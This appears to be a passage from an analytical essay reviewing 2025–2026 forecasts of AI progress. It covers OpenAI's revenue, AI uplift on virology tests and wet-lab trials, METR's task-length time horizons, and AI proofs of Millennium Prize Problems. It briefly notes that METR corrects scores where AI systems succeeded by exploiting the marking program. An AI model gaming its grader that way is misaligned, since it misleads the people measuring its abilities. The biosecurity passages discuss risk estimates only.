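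Then OpenAI's growth stopped. In September, news outlets had widely reported that its annualised revenue was $70 billion. Mills (2026) explained in October, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that the figure was about $50 billion by OpenAI's usual accounting. The $70 billion came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method so that investors could compare the two companies. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales.

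OpenAI's revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Two more months at that pace would have raised it from roughly $50 billion at the end of September to about $66 billion at the end of November. But it was still roughly $50 billion, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). A forecast that extended this trend from the end of September was therefore about 31% too high, while a forecast of no change was right. OpenAI seems to have made a similar mistake, since the November figure was about 20% below its internal expectations.

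Applying the same trend to the uncorrected $70 billion would have produced a forecast of $92 billion, 1.8 times the actual figure. The starting figure would have been too high by a factor of 1.4 and the growth by a factor of 1.3. Those errors are about as large as the ones behind the 2025 survey's forecast, but in the other direction.

Two flat months at one company are weak evidence about the industry. Forlini's report attributes them partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model. Customers who leave OpenAI may pay Anthropic instead, which is why You and Bye combined the two companies' revenue. Still, with OpenAI at $50 billion, Anthropic would need $175 billion, 2.7 times its July level, for the pair to reach the $225 billion that Todd forecast for the end of December. Todd conceded in October that his forecast might be too high. The superforecasters' $90 billion and Cotra's $110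 billion are almost certainly too low, since OpenAI's November revenue and Anthropic's July revenue already total $115 billion.

Annualised revenue is a loose measure because it can extend a quarter, a month or even a single day to a full year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it does the calculation, but Landymore reports that it combines subscription income with a projection of how much customers will use its products. Switching between the two ways of counting partner sales changed OpenAI's figure by $20 billion, more than the 2025 survey's median forecast. Resolution criteria for a revenue question need to specify the accounting method as well as the date.

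### Underestimating AI's knowledge of biology

Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave a median 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. OpenAI did raise it, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.49. Many respondents had argued that AI would struggle to devise a truly new kind of threat. They may well have been right, but a model could also be rated high for giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5.2 seems to have met this second criterion.

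Specialists made a similar mistake. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Participants gave an overall estimate, then one for each of 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a particular ability by early 2026. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% overall, but at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

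That test, developed with 57 virologists, has 322 multiple-choice questions about solving problems in practical laboratory work, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts on questions matched to their fields.

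Most participants in the risk study thought AI would not match the best of five expert teams until after 2030. Williams and colleagues then tested teams of virologists and found that o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably met another of the scenarios by giving strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

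### When the condition in a forecast comes true early

"If AI can do this, the risk rises to that" is a conditional forecast. It is connected to the overall forecast by the law of total probability. If *E* is the epidemic and *C* is the condition that AI matches the top virologists by early 2026, then

$$P(E) = P(C)\,P(E \mid C) + \bigl(1 - P(C)\bigr)\,P(E \mid \text{not } C)$$

Suppose an expert gives *C* a 5% chance and puts the risk at 1.5% if *C* is true and 0.24% if it is false. The overall risk is then 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.24%, or about 0.3%. Once the expert learns that *C* is true, the overall forecast rises to 1.5%, about five times as high. The expert has not changed any opinion about how AI affects epidemics.

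The median expert's 0.3% therefore depended on a belief about timing that was already wrong when the study came out. An expert who held both median views could have given *C* at most a 20% chance, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already contributes 0.3%. The medians may come from different people, so they need not fit together exactly. A reader who quoted only the 0.3% would have been using a forecast that the experts themselves had reason to abandon.

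However, moving straight to 1.5% would also be a mistake if the way the condition came true changes what it means. An expert might have assumed that any AI able to match top virologists on the test would also be very useful in a laboratory. When AI passes the test five years early, it may mean that practical help is arriving early too, or that the test is a weaker sign of practical help than the expert had thought. In the second case, the 1.5% needs revising as well.

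Later evidence supports the second explanation, at least for the models of 2025. In a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Of those with internet access alone, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict these results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median predictions were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%.

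The percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI, but it rules out anything like the 27% forecasters expected. The result also applies only to laboratory bench work. On biology tasks done at a computer, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI let people with limited training perform at or above expert level.

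Before learning the trial's results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a median risk of 0.3% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. That matches the earlier study's overall figure, even though AI had by then met the condition under which that study's forecasters had put the risk at 1.5%. The comparison is imperfect, because the participants were different, some may not have known about o3's result, and the later question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. But it gives reason to doubt that people revise their forecasts as their conditional answers imply. After seeing the trial's results, the median forecaster lowered the risk to 0.2%.

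Conditional forecasts can still guide policy when their timing is wrong, because a government can prepare for the condition without knowing when it will arrive. In Williams and colleagues' study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI models also had stronger safeguards and companies selling synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. Governments have more reason to adopt such measures in advance if the condition might arrive five years early.

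Parry and colleagues also collected new conditional forecasts, based on laboratory success instead of test scores. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median risk estimate would rise to 0.7%. Forecasters did not expect this soon. They predicted success rates with AI of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts could prove as wrong as the ones for the virology test, but researchers can check the condition by repeating the trial with current models.

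## Forecasts of how long a task AI can complete

Benchmarks scored as percentages soon stop measuring AI progress because scores cannot rise above 100%. METR's time horizon has no such limit because it measures the length of tasks AI can complete, and there are always longer tasks. Forecasts of it have still gone out of date quickly. Ajeya Cotra withdrew one as too low after seven weeks. An AI system had almost reached an expert panel's forecast for the end of 2026 before the panel's survey closed in May. By then METR was also running short of tasks that the best systems could not do. In November it published results on longer tasks, which suggest that Cotra's first forecast was too low and its replacement too high.

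### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the method. It needs a set of self-contained tasks that a program can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original set had 170 tasks, and the version METR used from January 2026 had 228.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions as the AI system. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Tasks usually get about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times, for example because too few people succeeded, and it used an expert's figure instead.

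The AI system then makes six attempts at each task. METR's staff look for successes that came from exploiting the marking program instead of doing the work, and correct the scores. They then fit a logistic curve to the results:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and each system has its own *α* and *β*. Every doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by *β*. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the log-odds reach zero. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the 80% time horizon is the length at which the log-odds equal ln 4:

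$$t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta} \qquad\qquad t_{80} = t_{50}\times 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}$$

Suppose a system has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, close to what METR found for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. The 50% figure is 5.2 times the 80% figure, or 2.4 doublings, so *β*, the slope of the logistic curve per doubling of task length, is about 0.59. On that curve, the system has a 64% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 91% chance of completing a one-hour task.

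A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the system works alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average, and the chance varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

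### Why the doubling time fell from seven months to four

The seven-month doubling time dates from March 2025, and the one of a little over four months from the revision of January 2026. METR published enough figures to show where the difference came from:

| Tasks | Models | Doubling time | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 |
| Original set | Since 2023 | 165 days | 2.2 |
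| Revised set | Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 |

Leaving out models from before 2023 adds about 0.3 doublings a year, and changing the measurement adds about 0.6. So a little over a third of the apparent speed-up came from faster progress among newer models. The rest came from new tasks and re-estimates of models METR had already measured. The split is approximate because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models.

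METR's estimate of the growth between two models rose when it revised its tasks. On the original tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of 289 minutes, a 54-fold increase. On the revised tasks, the figures were 3.5 and 320 minutes, a 91-fold increase. Most of the difference between the two growth estimates came from GPT-4's lower time horizon on the revised tasks. METR had added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and altered 53, and it thinks the new set has a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also switched to new testing software, which made little difference.

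Progress does seem to have sped up, though. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had already estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 on the original tasks, compared with about 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

Part of the growth in time horizons since GPT-4 may have been easier because models were crossing the range below 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that extra length adds little difficulty. But growth was also fast above that range, where longer tasks are harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months.

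*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models and expected a return to the older, slower rate in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and could not keep expanding it so fast once it took up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. This is a good kind of reason to expect a slowdown because it identifies a limit and roughly when that limit should take effect.

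### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Cotra forecast the year-end 50% time horizon on January 14, 2026, two weeks before METR published its revision, and started from the long-run trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, at about five hours, and time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. At that rate, the longest would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra knew that growth might recently have been faster and raised the median to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40. This allowed for only slightly faster growth, since going from 20 to 24 hours is about a quarter of a doubling.

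METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on February 20, with an estimated task length of about 12 hours. Reaching the median forecast of 24 hours would take only one more doubling, and ten months were left. The forecast could be right only if progress became slower than even the long-run trend.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* supplements a single, very uncertain measurement, which is weak evidence on its own, with other results. Of the 19 software engineering tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 completed 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Outside that set, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, each of which would take one person weeks or months. Those jobs had unusually exact specifications, and Cotra judged that agents already had time horizons of more than 100 hours on work of that kind.

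On March 5 Cotra withdrew the forecast and guessed that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete tasks like METR's that were more than 100 hours long, if anyone could measure it. Reaching 100 hours from 12 in February would require the task length to double about every 3.3 months.

Some evidence supported a smaller revision. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% time horizon of Opus 4.6 lay on the same straight line as those of o3 and GPT-5.2, two earlier OpenAI models. Only the 50% figure had jumped. One commenter added that some METR staff suspected noise in the recent 50% estimates. If so, the 12-hour estimate that prompted the revision was somewhat too high. Dropping the January forecast was still right, because the individual task results did not depend on where the curve crossed 50%.

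### An expert panel's forecast of the 80% time horizon

Two months after Cotra's revision, a much larger group made a similar error. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In its eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The starting figure was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

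On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. With more than seven months of the year left, that was already above the public's median forecast and about 20 minutes below the experts'.

The median forecasts implied slower growth than METR's trends. Starting from 1.5 hours on April 20, METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days gives 3.7 hours at the end of December, and its doubling time since 2023, 131 days, gives 5.8 hours. All three medians were below 3.7 hours. Respondents could have used the faster rate, because METR had published it in January and says the trends for 50% and 80% success rates are very similar.

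The starting figure of 1.5 hours was also a problem, because it came from the models METR had finished measuring and not from the best system of April. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and sometimes publishes the result long after that. A forecaster who raised the starting figure to 3.1 hours on May 8 but kept the slow 196-day doubling time would have predicted about seven hours for the end of the year.

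The panel's longer forecasts implied an even sharper slowdown. The median expert expected AI to complete tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. Eight hours is 1.2 doublings above the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. If those doublings took the three years to the start of 2030, each would take 29 months, about four times slower than the long-run trend. The two medians may come from different people, so possibly no single expert expected this slowdown. But it closely resembles the flat trends in the IEA's solar projections. A panellist who expected a slowdown that large needed a reason to think it would begin in 2027.

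### How METR ran out of tasks

Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR has since added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

To find the length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the system often fails. Once it completes nearly everything, the curve crosses 50% among the last few tasks or beyond them, and each of those has a large effect. If only five tasks mattered, turning one failure into a success would raise the success rate by 20 percentage points. On a curve with the slope calculated above for Mythos Preview, a rise from 50% to 70% corresponds to a time horizon almost three times as long. The real calculation uses all the tasks, which softens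 this, but the intervals for the two newest models below are still much wider than the others:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
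| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |

If time horizons double every four months, a 12-fold interval covers more than a year of progress. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours fits inside the interval for Opus 4.6. By February, a model with a true time horizon of 15 hours could have produced much the same results as one with 40, so the measure could no longer separate the outcomes the forecast was meant to distinguish.

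A forecaster could have predicted in January 2026 that METR would run out of usable tasks before the end of December, the date of Cotra's forecast. The leading model was then at 5.3 hours, and the measure became unreliable at 16 hours, which is 1.6 doublings higher. A model would reach 16 hours around June at METR's faster rate, or around the start of October at the slower one. Anyone who writes a forecasting question about a benchmark can do the same calculation. If the median forecast is beyond the range where the test works, the question needs a second measure or a rule for what happens when the first one fails.

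Replacing the tasks gets harder as the systems improve. METR's January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. At four attempts each, timing people on a 16-hour task takes 64 hours of paid expert work, and a 160-hour task, roughly a working month, would take 640. Because the cost is proportional to the task's length, METR would have to pay about twice as much per task every four months to keep up with the recent trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned in April that the chart might soon be obsolete. Mythos Preview was the last model METR added to the chart in that form, and forecasters then had no new figure for six months.

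### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR published its replacement task set on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new set includes more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months.

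That rate is almost the same as the 3.5 months that *METR Time Horizons* calculated at the start of the year. The slowdown it expected had therefore not appeared by November, though its forecast also allowed for the slowdown to come in 2027.

If a working week means 40 hours and the figure refers to 50% success, METR's usual headline number, the result matches Cotra's 80th percentile from January and is well above the median of 24 hours. But it is far below the 100 hours guessed in March, and another doubling before the end of December would bring it only to 80. Cotra's revision would then have been in the right direction but too large. This conclusion depends heavily on the success rate, which Faisal does not give. If GPT-6 Astra completes week-long tasks 80% of the time, its 50% time horizon is probably well over 100 hours and the March guess was right. The change of tasks adds more doubt,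 since METR's much smaller change to its tasks in January moved some estimates by more than half.

The LEAP forecasts look too low on either reading. For Mythos Preview, the 50% time horizon was about five times the 80% one. If that ratio still holds, a 50% time horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% time horizon of about eight hours. That is more than twice the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 and matches the median expert's forecast for 2030.

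Other evidence points to faster growth than METR's chart shows. An investigation of Anthropic that METR published in early November found that the company's AI capabilities had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before (summarised in Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The investigators used Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and they attributed most of the continuing speed to AI's help with research. Time horizons show no such doubling of pace. The two results can both be correct, because the index covers one company and uses a different scale, but a forecaster who extends only the time-horizon trend leaves out this evidence.

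### What the time horizon leaves out

The most common objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They come with clear instructions, a program can score them, and they don't involve persuading a colleague or working out what a customer wants. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's knowledge work.

METR accepts most of these criticisms. It says an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, and that its task lengths are based on how long the work would take a new hire or freelancer, not someone who already knows the project. In its own studies, METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. But METR defends the trend, having found similar exponential growth in other fields, although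 the time horizons themselves differed widely. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

Results on the open-ended tasks in the November set support the objection. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A likely cause is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. These results describe current models, and the tests would need repeating with later ones to show how fast the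 gap is closing.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own work. The extrapolation put the best 80% time horizon on September 1 at 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes of human work, and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Comparing the same models on both sides reduces the gap to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. The paper also has some evidence on the rate of growth, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation did.

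Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation, which METR did not make. The extrapolation converted scores on a general index of AI ability into time horizons, and 26.7 hours is about three times the eight hours METR's November result implies if the working week refers to 50% success. Another part may come from impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. If nobody could complete 15% of the jobs in a company's records, an AI system would need to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With the slope calculated for Mythos Preview, that alone would cut the model's 80% time horizon to a fifth.

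Neither point explains the slow growth, which matters more to forecasters. If time horizons on real work are shorter than METR's but double as fast, a forecaster can correct for the gap and keep the trend. If they also grow more slowly, METR's chart will overstate progress on real work by more each year. Four months of data from one company are too little to tell which is true.

Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects estimates of AI time horizons much more than estimates of their doubling time. If METR overstated every task's length by 50%, all its time horizons would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for failed human attempts, small samples and estimated times. Counting the failed attempts raised time horizons by 28 to 47%, and a plausible systematic error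 in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. However, the public data can't show whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts, who finish faster. If it did, the longest tasks are harder than their recorded lengths suggest, and time horizons have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

As Cotra warned, long projects that a team can divide up are also a problem for the measure. METR tries to exclude work that splits easily into parts. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Most large software projects can be only partly divided. If they could be divided completely, a system that could reliably do two weeks of work could complete a project of any size by splitting it among copies of itself, and its time horizon would rise sharply without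 a comparable gain in ability.

Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. A colleague at METR has proposed measuring how long a task takes a large team instead of one person. The two measures have given similar results so far because METR's older tasks took only up to about 20 hours, but the results could soon differ. Anyone forecasting time horizons for 2027 or 2028 should state which measure they mean, because they could predict AI's abilities correctly and still miss the number by a wide margin if METR changed how it measures task length.

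## Forecasts of when AI would solve a great open problem in mathematics

METR measures tasks by how long people take to finish them, which is impossible for a great open problem in mathematics because nobody has solved it. In 2024 and 2025, most forecasters expected AI to need many more years to solve one. The best-known examples are the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation that supports research, offered $1 million each in 2000. Grigori Perelman solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002. AI solved two more between September and November 2026. Some forecasts that gave AI almost no chance of solving one by the end of 2027 will still score very well, because the question depends on a ruling from the institute that takes at least two years.

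### What forecasters expected

The most distant date came from the December 2024 round of a survey that Grace began in 2016. It covered more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. Individual respondents may not have had that year in mind. Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that in earlier rounds respondents matched years with probabilities, and analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers and then combined the curves.

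Under Todd's wording, a comparable problem outside Clay's list would also count. AI may therefore have reached the milestone in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. That was 17 months after the survey, in which the median respondent had expected it to take about 29 years.

LEAP put a more precise question to 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. It asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. The other groups gave similar answers, but experts disagreed widely with one another. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

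Experts who gave high probabilities cited AI's gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad, its rising scores on FrontierMath and a hopeful statement by the head of Google DeepMind. Those who gave low probabilities replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Several thought that only a new kind of AI could make the necessary conceptual breakthroughs. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from having anything serious to contribute.

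The experts' median forecasts work out to a 4 or 5% chance per year until 2030 and about 7% per year in the 2030s. They forecast very little acceleration, even though AI scores on hard mathematics problems had just risen about tenfold in five months. Todd, who had joined the panel, gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

### How one superforecaster reached 2%, 40% and 80%

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave a 2% chance for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

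Mayland began with the question's wording. "Substantially assist" meant that most of a panel of five expert mathematicians would have to call AI's contribution original, important and probably impossible without AI. "Solved" meant that the Clay Mathematics Institute had declared the problem solved. Under the institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, it considers a solution only after a suitable journal has published it, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. A "yes" by the end of 2027 therefore needed a published solution by the end of 2025, a few months away, and Mayland put the chance at almost zero.

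For the later dates, Mayland looked for a base rate. One solution in the 25 years since 2000 is a rate of 4% a year, which gives about a 19% chance of another by the end of 2030. Mayland thought this was too high, because the problems were already about 100 years old on average. By that count, there had been one solution in about 700 problem-years, which gives only about a 4% chance that one of the six open problems will be solved by the end of 2030.

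The longer view is flawed, though, because Clay chose problems that were still unsolved in 2000, which excluded similar problems solved earlier. Only the years since 2000 are a fair test, so 19% is the better figure. Both calculations also count solutions by people working without AI. The median expert's 20% for 2030 is therefore about what one would forecast from the past record alone, with almost nothing added for progress in AI.

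Mayland's forecast was well above the base rate, mainly because of a statement Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made in January 2025. Hassabis said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem. Mayland considered whether the statement was a serious estimate or publicity, gave it considerable weight, and was surprised that other panellists had not.

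Hassabis named the right problem, but a different company solved it, about two months later than he predicted. The statement deserved more weight than a general prediction about AI because it named a short period and came from people already working on one problem. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026) recalls predicting from January 2026 on that DeepMind would solve Navier–Stokes by the end of the year, because leading experts were working with the company. Todd also found that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Advances they expected in six months usually took between six and 18.

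Finally, Mayland did a pre-mortem, imagining that the forecast had failed and asking why. Problems that are extremely hard for people might be easier for AI, or Mayland might have believed too much hype and AI progress would stall. The first mistake seemed more likely, since DeepMind was already using its systems on the problem and they would not get worse. That result is normally a reason to raise the forecast before publishing it, unless the less likely mistake would be much larger. Mayland may already have raised it.

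### The proofs of 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) allows a proof either that blow-up can happen or that it cannot. On November 20, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up without an outside force, which Terence Tao discusses in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

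On October 26 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. It settles half of another Millennium problem, but the other half, known as the mass gap, was still open in late November. Credit for both of OpenAI's results is disputed. Buckmaster says the company used a method from his unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. The committee found in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind the Yang–Mills proof.

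Also on November 20, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean lets people write "sorry" where a proof is missing, and He had recently given the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a statement still marked that way. The next day, the community that maintains Lean certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

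### A correct proof and a "no"

None of these results has yet settled LEAP's question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) specifies that the question resolves "yes" if there are credible reports by Clay that AI, or people with substantial AI assistance, have found a solution, and "no" otherwise. Even if a journal had published the Navier–Stokes proof on the day of its release, the two-year wait would not end until September 2028. The question for 2027 will almost certainly resolve "no" unless Clay changes its rules or announces its opinion early.

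That affects the Brier scores, where lower is better. The table compares the scores that forecasts for the end of 2027 will get under LEAP's criteria with those they would get if the question had asked only whether a proof would exist. The last row shows a hypothetical forecaster who expected the proofs but ignored the details of the criteria.

| Probability for the end of 2027 | Score if LEAP's question resolves "no" | Score if a proof were enough |
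|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
| Todd, 7% | 0.005 | 0.86 |
| Median expert, 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Invented forecaster, 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The ranking reverses. Mayland read the rules and answered the question as written, so will deserve the good score. But somebody who gave 2% because they thought AI could never do such mathematics will get the same score. Anyone who later uses these scores to choose advisers on AI could therefore choose people who were badly wrong about it. Todd judged the 7% forecast by the event and called it "woefully off", though it will probably count as one of Todd's better forecasts. LEAP also collected written reasons, so its analysts could separate the panellists who cited the two-year wait from those who doubted AI.

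The experts' medians are hard to interpret for the same reason, because they combine two kinds of answer. An expert who applied the wait strictly would have given 2027 a probability near zero, yet three-quarters gave it at least 3%. Most of them were apparently forecasting the mathematical solution itself, at least partly. Others explained that Clay's rules made both 2027 and 2030 nearly impossible, however good AI became.

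The 2030 question is still uncertain even though the proofs exist. A journal would have to publish one of them by the end of 2028, because Clay waits two years before deciding whether a solution has general acceptance and deserves detailed study. Clay then appoints a committee of at least three people, which has no fixed deadline. The award for the Poincaré conjecture came seven years after publication. Clay may also decline to award a prize if it cannot decide who deserves the credit, so the dispute over Navier–Stokes could prevent an award.

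Mayland's 40% for 2030 therefore implied a higher probability that AI would produce a solution in time. If Mayland gave Clay a 60% chance of finishing by 2030 once a solution was published, the implied chance of publication by the end of 2028 was 0.40 / 0.60, or 67%. A forecaster with the same view of AI who expected another seven-year wait would have given 2030 a probability of almost zero.

The delay matters much less for the 2040 forecast, because even a seven-year wait would leave time to recognise a solution published in 2033. The median expert still gave a 40% chance that Clay would recognise no AI solution by 2040. That forecast is better evidence that the panel underestimated AI than the forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are. The 2024 survey's median of 2054 is even more striking, and Clay's delay could explain only a few years of it.

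### Separating the proof from the prize

LEAP could have avoided most of this by asking separately whether a correct solution to a listed problem will be public by a given date, and whether Clay will recognise that solution within, say, five years of publication. Forecasters would then get separate scores for their predictions about AI and about Clay. The first question should also count a proof from the day of its release, even if experts confirm it only after the deadline.

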